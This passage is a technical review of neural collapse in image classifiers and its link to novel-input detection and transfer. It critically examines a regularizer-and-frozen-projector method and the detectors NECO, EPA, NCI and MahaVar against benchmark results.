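The formal statement assumes only that each distribution converges to a point, which is not enough because a vanishing share of the features could spread out so widely that the entropy stays high. The proof therefore also assumes that each class's entropy diverges to negative infinity. This holds whenever each class's variance shrinks to zero, since a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given covariance.

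High entropy rules out complete collapse, but low entropy does not prove it, because entropy also tends to minus infinity if all features flatten onto a plane, even if the classes remain widely scattered within it. The proposition also does not cover novel inputs. The paper's abstract describes a theoretical framework linking collapse to detection and transfer, but for detection the link is entirely empirical.

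### The nearest-neighbour regularizer

A network cannot compute the entropy of its features exactly, so Harun and colleagues estimate it from the distances between neighbouring features in a training batch. Dropping the constants from a standard estimator gives the penalty

L_reg = −(1/N) Σ_n log min_{i≠n} ‖z̄_n − z̄_i‖

Here N is the batch size and z̄_n is the feature of example n, rescaled so that a few very long features do not dominate the distances. The total loss is cross-entropy plus α L_reg, with α = 0.05 in the main experiments.

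The regularizer pushes hardest on features that have nearly merged. Suppose a batch has four features, two of them 0.01 apart and the other two each at distance 1 from their nearest neighbour. The penalty is −(2 log 0.01 + 2 log 1)/4 = 2.30. If the close pair moves apart to a distance of 0.1, the penalty falls by half, to 1.15. If the pair had started 1 apart, the same extra 0.09 would have lowered the penalty by only 0.04.

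The penalty does not use class labels, but in a tight cluster a feature's nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same class, so pushing neighbours apart mostly spreads out individual classes. In a VGG17, an image network with 17 layers, the penalty raised NC1 in the targeted layer from 1.308 to 2.175. Entropy and NC1 had a correlation of 0.88 across the layers of such networks.

More spreading helps transfer but eventually reduces accuracy on the known classes. In a smaller experiment with ten known classes and no projector, raising α from 0 to 1 lowered the average transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0% but raised the error on the known classes from 9.2% to 12.8%.

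### The frozen projector

The encoder is the network up to the regularized layer. Harun and colleagues add a projector after it, with one linear layer that expands the feature from 512 entries to 2,048 and a second that reduces it back to 512. A ReLU between them sets negative entries to zero. A trainable classifier follows the projector. Transfer uses the encoder's feature, while detection and ordinary classification use the whole network.

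The projector's weights form a simplex ETF and never change during training. The standard matrix for this is

M = √(D/(D − 1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/D)

where D is the width of the layer, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones.

Harun and colleagues reason that collapsed layers tend toward a simplex ETF, so fixing the projector in that shape should encourage collapse without harming accuracy. But D is the number of entries in a feature, not the number of classes. Multiplying a feature by M subtracts the average of its entries from each entry, then scales the result up by 0.1% when D = 512. This square layer barely changes the distances between features, so it cannot by itself pull the features of a class together. Any collapse in the projector must come from the trained encoder, the ReLU or the other parts of the design.

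Three of those other parts also matter:

- **L2 normalization** fixes the length of the projector's output. Harun and colleagues adopt it from Haas and colleagues as a way to strengthen collapse.
- **Label smoothing** sets the target probability of the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the rest evenly. Harun and colleagues use it to speed up collapse in the projector and classifier.
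- **Group normalization** replaces batch normalization in the encoder. Batch normalization rescales activations with statistics from many images, and these may not suit images of new classes. Group normalization uses only the image at hand. Harun and colleagues combine it with weight standardization, which rescales the weights themselves.

The additions are cheap. Training time and the number of arithmetic operations both grew by less than 0.3%.

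### Results on ImageNet-100

The known data were ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images. Harun and colleagues trained each main network for 100 epochs with AdamW and measured detection with the energy score. (The paper prints this score with the wrong sign, but its plots correctly show higher values for known images.) They tested both detection and transfer on the same eight novel datasets.

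The table compares ordinary networks with networks that use the full method. All values except NC1 are percentages, and those that involve novel data are averages over the eight novel datasets. For networks that use the full method, transfer error is measured at the encoder and the other values at the projector. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

| Network | FPR95 | Transfer error | Error on known classes | NC1 |
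|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.92 → 65.10 | 49.54 → 41.85 | 12.18 → 12.62 | 0.766 → 0.393 |
| ResNet18 | 97.40 → 69.70 | 49.42 → 47.72 | 15.38 → 16.14 | 1.110 → 0.341 |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.17 → 83.16 | 52.68 → 52.63 | 31.78 → 32.04 | 2.467 → 2.748 |

Detection improves greatly for VGG17 and ResNet18, but from a very low level. A score that ranks images at random accepts 95% of novel images when it accepts 95% of known ones, so the ordinary VGG17 did no better than chance. The remaining error is also high, with even the improved VGG17 accepting about two thirds of the novel images as known.

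Performance varied widely between datasets. The next table gives FPR95 for VGG17 on each one. It includes results for NECO, a detector by Ben Ammar and colleagues that builds on collapsed geometry, applied to the ordinary network.

| Novel dataset | Ordinary network, energy | Ordinary network, NECO | New network, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 96.02 | 83.20 | 60.85 |
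| CIFAR-100 | 97.16 | 26.41 | 48.23 |
| Flowers-102 | 97.94 | 87.94 | 42.35 |
| NINCO (objects outside ImageNet) | 93.11 | 78.74 | 67.69 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 95.19 | 83.45 | 56.51 |
| Aircrafts-100 | 98.59 | 83.53 | 99.04 |
| Oxford Pets-37 | 87.33 | 96.76 | 76.32 |
| STL-10 | 94.05 | 82.49 | 69.84 |
| Average | 94.92 | 77.82 | 65.10 |

The new network accepted 99% of the aircraft as known, slightly more than before. Some of the other errors may not be real, because the known and novel classes overlap. Oxford Pets contains boxers and Chihuahuas, which are both among the 100 known classes, so the test counts a detector as wrong when it correctly accepts a photograph of a boxer as known. Similarly, STL-10 has dog and cat classes, and ImageNet-100 includes tabby cats and many breeds of dog. Overlap cannot explain most of the remaining error, however, because the new network still accepted 68%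 of the images in NINCO, whose creators removed all overlap with ImageNet.

NECO lowered the ordinary VGG17's average FPR95 by 17 points without changing the network or its degree of collapse, so the ordinary features contained useful information that the energy score missed. The new method had a lower average FPR95 than NECO for all three networks: 65.10% against 77.82% for VGG17, 69.70% against 88.13% for ResNet18, and 83.16% against 85.67% for ViT-Tiny. But NECO was better on CIFAR-100 and aircraft for VGG17, and on four of the eight datasets for ViT-Tiny. The two methods differ in both network and score, and applying NECO to the new networks would help to separate the effects of each.

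### Collapse and depth within a network

Comparing layers of the same network bears most directly on the paper's main claim. The table shows the change from encoder to projector in five networks trained with the full method.

| Network | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.175 → 0.393 | 87.62 → 65.10 | 41.85 → 66.36 |
| ResNet18 | 1.762 → 0.341 | 86.17 → 69.70 | 47.72 → 63.08 |
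| ResNet34 | 0.737 → 0.252 | 85.06 → 70.52 | 50.65 → 61.60 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.769 → 2.748 | 90.89 → 83.16 | 52.63 → 63.53 |
| ViT-Small | 1.610 → 0.822 | 91.37 → 82.14 | 51.05 → 62.61 |

In every network, the projector had collapsed more, detected novel images better and transferred worse. Harun and colleagues found the same pattern across all the layers of a VGG17 on four novel datasets. NC1, which falls as collapse gets stronger, had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error.

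These correlations cannot separate the effects of collapse from those of depth. Later layers are more collapsed, but they also respond to more complex patterns and come after more processing. The calculation also rescales the errors for each dataset so that the best layer gets 0 and the worst gets 1. A range of detection errors from 99.0% to 99.7% on one dataset would therefore count as much as a range from 50% to 90% on another.

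The detection results for encoders are also hard to interpret because the energy score needs logits, and the network's only classifier comes after the projector. Harun and colleagues do not explain in the appendix how they obtained logits for the encoder. They probably trained an extra probe on its features, since the tables list a separate error for it on the known classes (15.52% for VGG17, against 12.62% for the projector). If so, the comparison also involves two different classifiers, one trained with the network and one added afterwards. The energy score depends on the size of the logits, so the difference in classifiers could account for some of the gap in detection. A nearest-neighbour score would avoid this problem because it works directly on features.

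### Which parts of the method improve detection

Harun and colleagues also changed one part of the VGG17 design at a time. The table orders these versions by NC1 in the projector, from strongest to weakest collapse. The FPR95 values are for the projector, and the transfer errors are for the encoder.

| Version | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier also fixed as a simplex ETF | 0.088 | 69.49 | 57.42 |
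| No entropy regularizer | 0.260 | 67.46 | 44.56 |
| Projector twice as wide | 0.320 | 69.73 | 43.33 |
| Batch instead of group normalization | 0.372 | 69.47 | 51.96 |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 | 45.37 |
| Full method | 0.393 | 65.10 | 41.85 |
| Regularizer twice as strong | 0.428 | 65.87 | 42.62 |
| Squared error instead of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84 | 59.56 |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00 | 39.38 |
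| No L2 normalization | 0.579 | 68.93 | not reported |

All five versions with stronger collapse than the full method detected novel images less well. If stronger collapse were the main reason for better detection, these versions, at the top of the table, should have had the lowest FPR95. The correlation between NC1 and FPR95 over the ten versions is only 0.07, or about 0.2 without the one-layer projector. This is weak evidence against a small effect, because most versions had similar NC1 values and the tables don't include the spread across repeated runs. But differences in collapse clearly do not explain most of the differences in detection here.

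The number of projector layers mattered most. With one layer instead of two, FPR95 rose from 65.10% to 87.37%, although NC1 was practically the same. The one-layer projector was no better than its encoder, which had an FPR95 of 86.55% despite a much higher NC1 of 1.673.

The form of the frozen matrix may explain this. A single layer that maps 512 entries to 512 does little more than subtract the average entry from each one, so the one-layer projector's output is close to the encoder's feature scaled to length one. The large drop in NC1 would then come mostly from L2 normalization. In the two-layer version, the ReLU and the wider middle layer can change the features much more. The paper does not test which of these is responsible.

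Freezing the projector also helped, giving an FPR95 of 65.10%, against 74.00% for a trainable projector of the same size. But the version with the trainable projector was still 21 points better than the ordinary VGG17, which has no projector and none of the paper's other mechanisms. The fixed simplex therefore accounts for less of the improvement than the headline comparison suggests.

Two of the changes, freezing the projector and adding L2 normalization, each lowered both NC1 and FPR95, which fits the claim that collapse helps detection. Most of the 3.8-point gain from L2 normalization came from the flower images, where FPR95 fell from 62.35% to 42.35%. Detection on ImageNet-R became slightly worse with L2 normalization.

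Fixing the classifier as well produced by far the strongest collapse in the table, but it raised FPR95 by 4.4 points and transfer error by 15.6. Harun and colleagues conclude that forcing collapse in the classifier is not the best choice.

### What the entropy regularizer contributes

Adding the entropy regularizer lowered average FPR95 in the projector from 67.46% to 65.10% and also weakened collapse there, raising NC1 from 0.260 to 0.393. In the encoder, NC1 rose from 1.308 to 2.175 and FPR95 fell from 90.83% to 87.62%. This is the opposite of what the main claim predicts.

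The effect on detection is too small and uneven to establish that weaker collapse helps. The regularizer improved detection in the projector on five datasets and worsened it on three. The largest gain was eight points on Oxford Pets, one of the datasets that overlap with the known classes. Without repeated training runs, the average difference of 2.4 points could be due to chance. Doubling the regularizer's strength did not improve detection further.

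The entropy regularizer also had a modest effect on transfer, reducing error from 44.56% to 41.85%. Group normalization mattered far more. The version with batch normalization had a transfer error of 51.96%, worse than the ordinary VGG17's 49.54%, even though it included the entropy regularizer. The VGG17's gain in transfer therefore depends on changing the normalization. Collapse alone does not predict transfer. The encoder trained with squared error had a slightly higher NC1 than the full method's encoder (2.267 against 2.175), but its transfer error was almost 18 points higher.

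### Comparisons that do not fit the claim

The ordinary VGG17 was worse than the regularized encoder at both detection, with an FPR95 of 94.92% against 87.62%, and transfer, with an error of 49.54% against 41.85%. It had collapsed more, with an NC1 of 0.766 against 2.175, which should have made it worse at transfer but better at detection. The ordinary ResNet18 was also worse than its regularized counterpart at both tasks despite stronger collapse. One layer can therefore be better than another at both tasks, although these results do not show that a single layer could be the best possible for both.

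The detection results in this comparison have the same weakness as the comparison between encoder and projector. The ordinary network's logits came from its own classifier, while the regularized encoder's probably came from a separate probe, so the difference in detection might reflect the classifiers as well as the features.

The ViT-Tiny result avoids this problem because each version used its own classifier. Average FPR95 fell from 90.17% to 83.16% while NC1 rose from 2.467 to 2.748. The paper's measures of self-duality and the nearest-class-mean rule also moved away from collapse, and only the measure of equal angles moved toward it. But more than half of the average gain came from CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell from 91.70% to 60.81%, so the improvement may have little to do with collapse in general.

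The choice of optimizer complicates all these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues use the term "partial neural collapse" for a state in which only some of the four properties hold. In one comparison, the AdamW network with the best self-duality had an NC1 of 0.01, as low as any other network's, but its self-duality measure was 0.49, farther from collapse than SGD's 0.13. Harun and colleagues used AdamW for their main experiments, so a low NC1 in those experiments may indicate tight classes without the full geometry of neural collapse.

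They also trained VGG17 with SGD. The full method reduced NC1 to 0.087 and average FPR95 to 60.81%, the best detection result in the paper. The ordinary SGD network had an FPR95 of 89.69%. This seems to favour strong collapse, but the values behind the average look suspicious. FPR95 was between 67.35% and 67.77% on NINCO, birds, aircraft, pets and STL-10, whereas with AdamW it ranged from 56.51% to 99.04%. The results for NECO on ResNet18 show the same value, 90.05%, for all five datasets. Both patterns may come from a mistake in evaluating the networks or copying the results.

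This pattern does not appear on the other three datasets, where the full method averaged an FPR95 of 49.6% with SGD and 50.5% with AdamW. Collapse was more than four times stronger with SGD, but FPR95 was only 0.9 percentage points lower, so even this comparison gives little reason to think that the extra collapse improved detection.

### Later evidence on the trade-off

In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off by changing the softmax temperature, which divides the logits during training. A high temperature makes the first predictions almost uniform, so the network has to enlarge its logits to lower the loss. In these experiments, the growth concentrated in a few directions, and the features became compressed. The logits of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 varied in 99 directions with ordinary training but in only 72 when they started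 small.

Compression improved detection with NECO but harmed transfer. For ResNet-18, AUROC rose from 0.637 to 0.770 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, and from 0.778 to 0.875 with the datasets reversed. A vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset gained much less, from 0.924 to 0.940 and from 0.981 to 0.983. Masarczyk and colleagues measured transfer by how far the last layer's accuracy on new classes fell short of the best layer's. This shortfall grew from 19% to 50% in the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

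These results support a trade-off between compression and transfer, but they do not isolate the effect of neural collapse. A simplex of 100 classes needs 99 directions, so a network whose logits use only 72 cannot form the full simplex. Masarczyk and colleagues therefore treat their finding as a departure from neural collapse. The detection results also rely on NECO, which measures how much of a feature lies in the main directions of the known data. Compressing the known data into fewer directions changes that measurement directly, and other scores might not benefit. The gains also start from a low level. Even on the compressed ResNet-18, NECO did worse here than maximum softmax probability did on an ordinary ResNet-18 in Ding and colleagues' experiments, although the sets of novel images were not identical.

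*Prototype Fusion* (2026) accepts the trade-off that Harun and colleagues describe but also uses earlier layers to detect novel inputs. It averages the normalized features of each class at intermediate layers and scores an input by its similarity to these averages, using structure that exists before full collapse. Including those layers would have little reason behind it if detection simply improved with collapse. Harun and colleagues' results do not rule out this approach, because they scored intermediate layers only with energy, which can miss information in the features.

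## Detectors built on the collapsed geometry

Four post-hoc detectors, published between 2023 and 2026, score inputs using the geometry of neural collapse, though none requires the collapse to be complete. NECO and EPA measure how much of a feature lies in the subspace of the known classes. NCI measures how well a feature lines up with the weights of the predicted class, and MahaVar measures how much the feature's distances to the class means vary.

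### Novel data at right angles to the class means

Ben Ammar and colleagues base NECO on a pattern they call NC5, which they add to the four properties of neural collapse. As training proceeds, the average feature of a novel dataset becomes nearly orthogonal to every class mean. They measure this with

(1/C) Σ_c |μ_c · m| / (‖μ_c‖ ‖m‖)

where m is the average feature of the novel dataset. The value is zero when m is at right angles to all the class means.

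They tracked this measure in a ResNet-18 over 350 epochs and in a vision transformer, ViT-B, over 6,000 training steps. CIFAR-10 was the known data, and CIFAR-100 and house numbers were the novel data. The measure fell to low values in both networks, and lower in ViT-B. When they fine-tuned a ViT-B on ImageNet, the measure started at 0.2 or less and fell only slightly. They suggest that the network's earlier training on the larger dataset ImageNet-21K had already lowered it most of the way.

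Chance partly explains a low value, since two random directions in the 768 dimensions of ViT-B's features have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Chance is a poorer explanation for ResNet-18, whose final features have no negative entries. Two such vectors can be orthogonal only if no entry is nonzero in both, so a low value for ResNet-18 means that novel images mostly activate different entries from known ones.

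### From a feature to a NECO score

NECO turns this pattern into a score in four steps:

1. Run principal component analysis on the training features. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the known data vary along them.
2. Keep the first d directions and project the new feature h onto them.
3. Divide the length of the projection by the length of the whole feature.
4. Multiply the result by the largest logit.

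The third step gives the ratio

‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

where P is the projection. If a feature has length 3 inside the subspace and length 4 outside it, its full length is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its ratio is 0.6. A feature with 4.8 inside and 1.4 outside has the same full length but a ratio of 0.96, so it looks more like known data.

The ratio is the "share in class plane" from the earlier three-class example, so it catches (1, 0, 1) but misses (3, 0, 0). It also cannot distinguish positions within the subspace. The feature (0.5, 0.866, 0) points halfway between two class means, yet its ratio is 1, the same as a class mean's.

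Multiplying by the largest logit helps with such features, because the halfway feature has a largest logit of 2.5 and a class mean has one of 5. But it also makes the score depend on the feature's length again, which the ratio had prevented. The feature (3, 0, 0) scores 15, three times as much as a typical known image. Ben Ammar and colleagues introduced this step mainly for vision transformers, whose features often have too few entries for a full simplex.

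The method most similar to NECO is ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. ViM uses h_⊥, the part of the feature that lies in the residual subspace and that NECO discards. It multiplies the length of h_⊥ by a constant and treats the result as the logit of an extra, "novel" class. The constant makes the extra logit about as large, on average, as the largest ordinary logit on training data. ViM treats an input as novel if softmax gives the extra class a high probability.

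By Pythagoras' theorem,

(‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖)² = 1 − (‖h_⊥‖ / ‖h‖)²

so NECO's ratio carries the same information as the residual's share of the feature. The two detectors differ in how they treat length. A feature with parts of length 3 and 4 and one with parts of 0.3 and 0.4 have the same ratio, but the first has a residual ten times as long, so ViM gives it a much larger extra logit.

### How many directions to keep

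NECO evidently benefits not only from the collapsed geometry but also from directions in which the features of known classes vary because collapse is incomplete. Ten classes in a simplex span nine directions, or ten if their overall mean also counts, so d should be about that size for CIFAR-10 if NECO used only the collapsed geometry. The best values Ben Ammar and colleagues found were 40 and 100 for ViT-B and 130 and 250 for ResNet-18, depending on the novel dataset. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, one of the best values was 470 out of 512 directions.

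The NECO paper's comparisons favour NECO because of how it chose d, the number of directions kept. For each novel dataset, it used the value of d that gave the lowest FPR95 on that same dataset. Users can't do this if they don't know what novel inputs will arrive. Performance changed little once d was large enough, so a fixed value might perform nearly as well. The paper suggests keeping enough directions to cover 90% of the variance of the known data.

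### A theorem about the average novel input

The theorem behind NECO assumes that NC1, NC2 and NC5 hold exactly. Under these assumptions, for some d, the average novel feature has a ratio of zero and every known feature has a ratio above zero. At full collapse the leading directions span the class means, and the average novel feature is orthogonal to all the class means, so it has no projection onto their span.

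Like Lanzillotta and colleagues' result, the theorem concerns only an average, so individual novel inputs can still have high ratios. The guarantee for known features is also weak, since a ratio of 0.001 would satisfy it.

Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge the first limit and hypothesize that novel data form a single cluster at right angles to the known classes. As evidence, they report that NC1 computed among the classes of the novel data stayed high or rose. This shows that the network did not separate those classes, but features scattered in every direction would also give a high NC1. Their plots show novel features close to the origin along the first two principal components, but with ten known classes, these components cover only part of the class subspace.

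### NECO's results

At publication, NECO had the best average results on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a ViT-B that divides images into 16×16-pixel patches. Its FPR95 averaged 27.51% over five novel datasets, compared with 29.46% for ViM. The difference of about two points is small enough that the choice of d could explain it.

The table compares NECO with its two factors and with ViM. DeiT is another vision transformer. Each cell gives average FPR95 and then AUROC.

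| Network | Largest logit alone | Ratio alone | NECO | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.13%, 0.930 | 33.77%, 0.915 | 27.51%, 0.941 | 29.46%, 0.936 |
| SwinV2 | 67.18%, 0.768 | 62.38%, 0.783 | 59.19%, 0.806 | 69.82%, 0.773 |
| DeiT | 67.52%, 0.759 | 88.76%, 0.601 | 63.90%, 0.774 | 81.83%, 0.791 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.15%, 0.695 | 84.83%, 0.719 | 71.36%, 0.789 | 76.59%, 0.743 |

The product does better than either factor in every row, which is good evidence that the ratio adds information to the logit. But the ratio is not a strong detector by itself. On ViT-B/16, where NECO does best, it is slightly worse than the largest logit alone.

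On DeiT, NECO had the lowest average FPR95 of the detectors tested, but its AUROC of 0.774 was below the Mahalanobis score's 0.816 and even the 0.791 of maximum softmax probability. The ratio alone was close to useless. Ben Ammar and colleagues suspect that DeiT's training by distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating another, prevents it from collapsing properly, but they did not test this.

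On the CIFAR datasets, NECO had the best averages for both ViT-B and ResNet-18, though some of its leads were very small. With ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 as the known data, its AUROC was 0.913, against 0.907 for NuSA, an older detector that splits features in a similar way. The lead of 1.28 percentage points given in the paper's text is over ViM, not NuSA.

NECO performed poorly on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. Its AUROC was 0.703, against 0.754 for maximum softmax probability, and it accepted 86% of the novel images. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 including all the CIFAR-10 classes, but CIFAR-100 has no class for cats, dogs or ships. It does have wolves, foxes and pickup trucks, so a more plausible explanation is that the novel images resemble known classes closely enough for their features to fall inside the same subspace.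 NECO did much better on this pair with the pretrained ViT-B, where its AUROC was 0.952.

### EPA

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, convert nearly the same ratio into an angle between the feature and the subspace:

θ = arccos(‖P(h − o)‖ / ‖h − o‖)

A ratio of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Converting the ratio to an angle does not change how a detector ranks inputs, since a higher ratio always gives a smaller angle. EPA can change the ranking because it measures features from the point o where the logits are as close to zero as possible, and it adds the softmax entropy to a multiple of the angle. Training data alone determine that multiple, so the user does not have to tune it on novel images.

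Both changes improved detection. Across three ImageNet networks and four novel datasets, the average AUROC was 0.909 for the angle alone, 0.825 for entropy alone, and 0.927 for the combination. With the overall feature mean as the origin, the combination reached only 0.904, about the same as ViM. Zhang and colleagues did not compare EPA with NECO.

### NCI and the weights of the predicted class

NECO and EPA use the subspace that all classes share. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the predicted class as well. Their detector, NCI (Neural Collapse Inspired), relies on a consequence of NC1 and NC3. Together, these two properties imply that

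h − μ_G → (‖μ_c − μ_G‖ / ‖w_c‖) · w_c

for every training example of class c. A known feature, once centred, should therefore point the same way as the weight vector of its predicted class. NCI's score is

cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ + α‖h‖₁

where c is the predicted class and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. The second term reflects the expectation that novel features are shorter than known ones.

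In the three-class example, the weight vectors have length 5 and μ_G is zero. With α = 0.1, a class mean scores 5.1. The feature (1, 0, 1) scores 3.74, and the feature halfway between two classes scores 2.64, so NCI distinguishes both from known data without a separate logit term. But (3, 0, 0) scores 5.3, more than the class mean. The length term also increases with length in any direction, so a long residual makes an input look more familiar, whereas ViM treats a long residual as a sign that the input is novel.

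Liu and Qin chose α from four values using images of random noise as validation data, so they did not need real novel images for tuning. The table gives their AUROC results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, along with the processing time per ImageNet image.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.898 | 0.816 | 0.857 | 6.85 |
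| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.874 | 10.31 |
| ViM | 0.919 | 0.844 | 0.882 | 9.55 |
| NECO | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.880 | 9.55 |
| SCALE | 0.860 | 0.903 | 0.882 | 7.01 |
| NCI | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.895 | 6.84 |

(For NCI on ImageNet, the results for individual datasets average 0.888, slightly more than the 0.886 the paper prints.)

NCI was the most consistent detector, though it was not the best on either benchmark. NECO did less well here than in its original paper. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.900, the same as the energy score and well below ViM.

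NCI is also faster. After the network has made its prediction, NCI needs only a few operations per feature entry, while NECO and ViM multiply the feature by a large matrix. The measured gap of 2.7 milliseconds is still surprisingly large, because the matrix step takes at most about four million multiplications for a feature with 2,048 entries, whereas ResNet-50 itself takes about four billion. The implementation probably accounts for much of the gap.

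Removing the length term left NCI's AUROC unchanged on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 0.886 to 0.844 on ImageNet. Liu and Qin attribute the drop to looser clusters in the ImageNet network, which make the direction of a feature less informative. Adding the term to a nearest-neighbour score raised its ImageNet AUROC from 0.824 to 0.864, so the benefit is not specific to NCI.

They also compared ways of measuring how close a feature is to the weight vector. On ImageNet, without the length term, the ordinary distance to the rescaled weight vector had an average AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.833 for the cosine and 0.844 for the cosine multiplied by ‖w_c‖. The distance should also work well at full collapse, so its poor result suggests that this network was far from the state the theorem describes.

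Among vision transformers, NCI's average AUROC was 0.936 on ViT-B/16, slightly below SCALE's 0.941. On SwinV2 it was 0.810, well above SCALE's 0.767 and ViM's 0.758. Kim and Yoon tested other trained versions of such networks and found that ViM outperformed NCI, scoring 0.864 against 0.829 on a ViT-B and 0.871 against 0.844 on a Swin-B.

### MahaVar and the variance of distances

Kim and Yoon built the MahaVar detector on their theorems about the variance of a feature's distances to the class means. Its score includes this variance.

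If ten class means of length one form a simplex, any two of them are √(20/9), or about 1.49, apart. A feature at one mean has a distance of 0 to that mean and 1.49 to each of the other nine. The average distance is 1.34 and the average squared distance is 2, so the variance of the distances is 2 − 1.34² = 0.2. A feature at the origin has a distance of 1 to every mean, so the variance of its distances is 0.

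MahaVar itself uses squared Mahalanobis distances, computed after L2 normalization. Its score is

−min_c d_c + α · Var_c(d_c)

where d_c is the squared distance to the mean of class c. The first term is the normalized Mahalanobis score of Müller and Hein, and α sets the weight of the variance.

Using squared Euclidean distances raises the variance for a feature at one of the ten class means from 0.2 to 0.44. The variance of squared distances to a simplex depends only on the feature's share in the span of the class means, by the formula given earlier. It therefore ranks normalized, centred features exactly as NECO's ratio does, and it also cannot distinguish a feature at a class mean from one halfway between two classes. In the three-class example, the first has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3, and the second has 1, 1 and 4. Both sets have a variance of 2, although only the first has one distance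 much smaller than the rest.

This helps explain why the variance is a poor detector without the first term. In tests on three ImageNet networks, the variance alone had an average AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.878 for the normalized Mahalanobis score and 0.886 for MahaVar. The variance does add information about the subspace that the nearest distance doesn't provide.

The next table gives average AUROC from Kim and Yoon's experiments. The first three columns are for ImageNet networks, and the last two are for ResNet-18 networks trained on the CIFAR datasets.

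| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.810 | 0.899 | 0.787 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.838 | 0.918 | 0.784 |
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.636 | 0.686 | 0.866 | 0.814 |
| ViM | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.792 |
| NCI | 0.882 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.904 | 0.814 |
| Normalized Mahalanobis | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.908 | 0.828 |
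| MahaVar | 0.882 | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.911 | 0.838 |

MahaVar improves on the normalized Mahalanobis score in every column, but by at most 0.012. Most of its advantage over the other detectors therefore comes from the older score. Although the averages improved, adding the variance made detection of house numbers much worse when CIFAR-10 was the known data, lowering AUROC from 0.902 to 0.852 and raising FPR95 from 60% to 84%.

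Kim and Yoon chose α using novel validation images, from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks and from TinyImageNet for the CIFAR networks. Both collections also supply test images. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that users will rarely have suitable novel images for tuning. On ResNet-50, dividing the variance by the nearest distance removed the need for α and worked equally well, with an AUROC of 0.884.

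### How far the theory explains MahaVar

Some of the ablations fit the theory. The variance helps only when it is computed over many classes. When Kim and Yoon used the 100 nearest classes or fewer, tuning on ResNet-50 set α to zero, which removes the variance term. The gain in AUROC was also smallest for ViT-B, the one network with too few feature dimensions for a full simplex of 1,000 classes. It was 0.003, compared with 0.012 for each of the other two networks. However, the evidence for a rule is weak, because there are only three networks and they also differ in design.

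Other results fit the theory less well. The theorems require features centred on μ_G before normalization, but MahaVar omits this step because it hurts performance in practice. On ResNet-50, centring lowered its AUROC from 0.882 to 0.853.

With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance in the experiments also acts much like ordinary squared distance, because Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to the variance in every direction to make the covariance invertible. After L2 normalization, the variances of ResNet-50's 2,048-entry feature sum to at most 1, so they average less than 0.0005, and the added constant is larger than the variance in most directions. This may be why replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean one lowered AUROC only from 0.886 to 0.880, averaged over the three ImageNet networks.

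### Comparing detectors across papers

FPR95 values from these papers are not always comparable. Liu and Qin report an AUROC of 0.816 and an FPR95 of 57% for maximum softmax probability on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Kim and Yoon report the same AUROC for it but an FPR95 of 68%. Maximum softmax probability has no settings to tune, so the gap probably comes from how the papers define FPR95. One may set the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs, and the other to reject 95% of novel ones.

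Detectors that use the geometry of the features apparently have no advantage when CIFAR-100 is the known data and CIFAR-10 is the novel data, a pair in which the novel images resemble the known classes. This weakness appears in several papers and is better established than any of the small leads. Kim and Yoon found an AUROC of 0.785 for maximum softmax probability, 0.783 for NCI, 0.764 for MahaVar and 0.709 for ViM. NECO failed on the same pair in its own paper. On a DenseNet-101, Liu and Qin measured an FPR95 of 85% for NCI and 66% for maximum softmax. The weakness does not extend to all near novel inputs, since MahaVar did better than maximum softmax on TinyImageNet.

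### Good detection and more collapse

A good benchmark result for one of these detectors shows that the features of a partly collapsed network still contain usable information, as they did in the ordinary ImageNet-100 networks on which NECO outperformed the energy score. Such a result does not show that more collapse would improve detection. Suppose NECO has an AUROC of 0.90 and maximum softmax has 0.85, and further training increases collapse and lowers these scores to 0.87 and 0.80. NECO's lead would grow from 0.05 to 0.07 even though collapse had made NECO worse.

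Only testing the same detector at several degrees of collapse can settle the question. Comparing different networks is a poor substitute. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that their pretrained ViT-B had collapsed more than ResNet-18 and detected novel inputs better, but ViT-B had also trained on millions of additional images, some of which may have shown objects like those in the novel datasets. They also trained a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 alone. Its accuracy was only 72%, yet its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.960, compared with 0.866 for a ResNet-18 with 95% accuracy. This surprising result needs replication, but it suggests that something other than pretraining or accuracy also affects detection.

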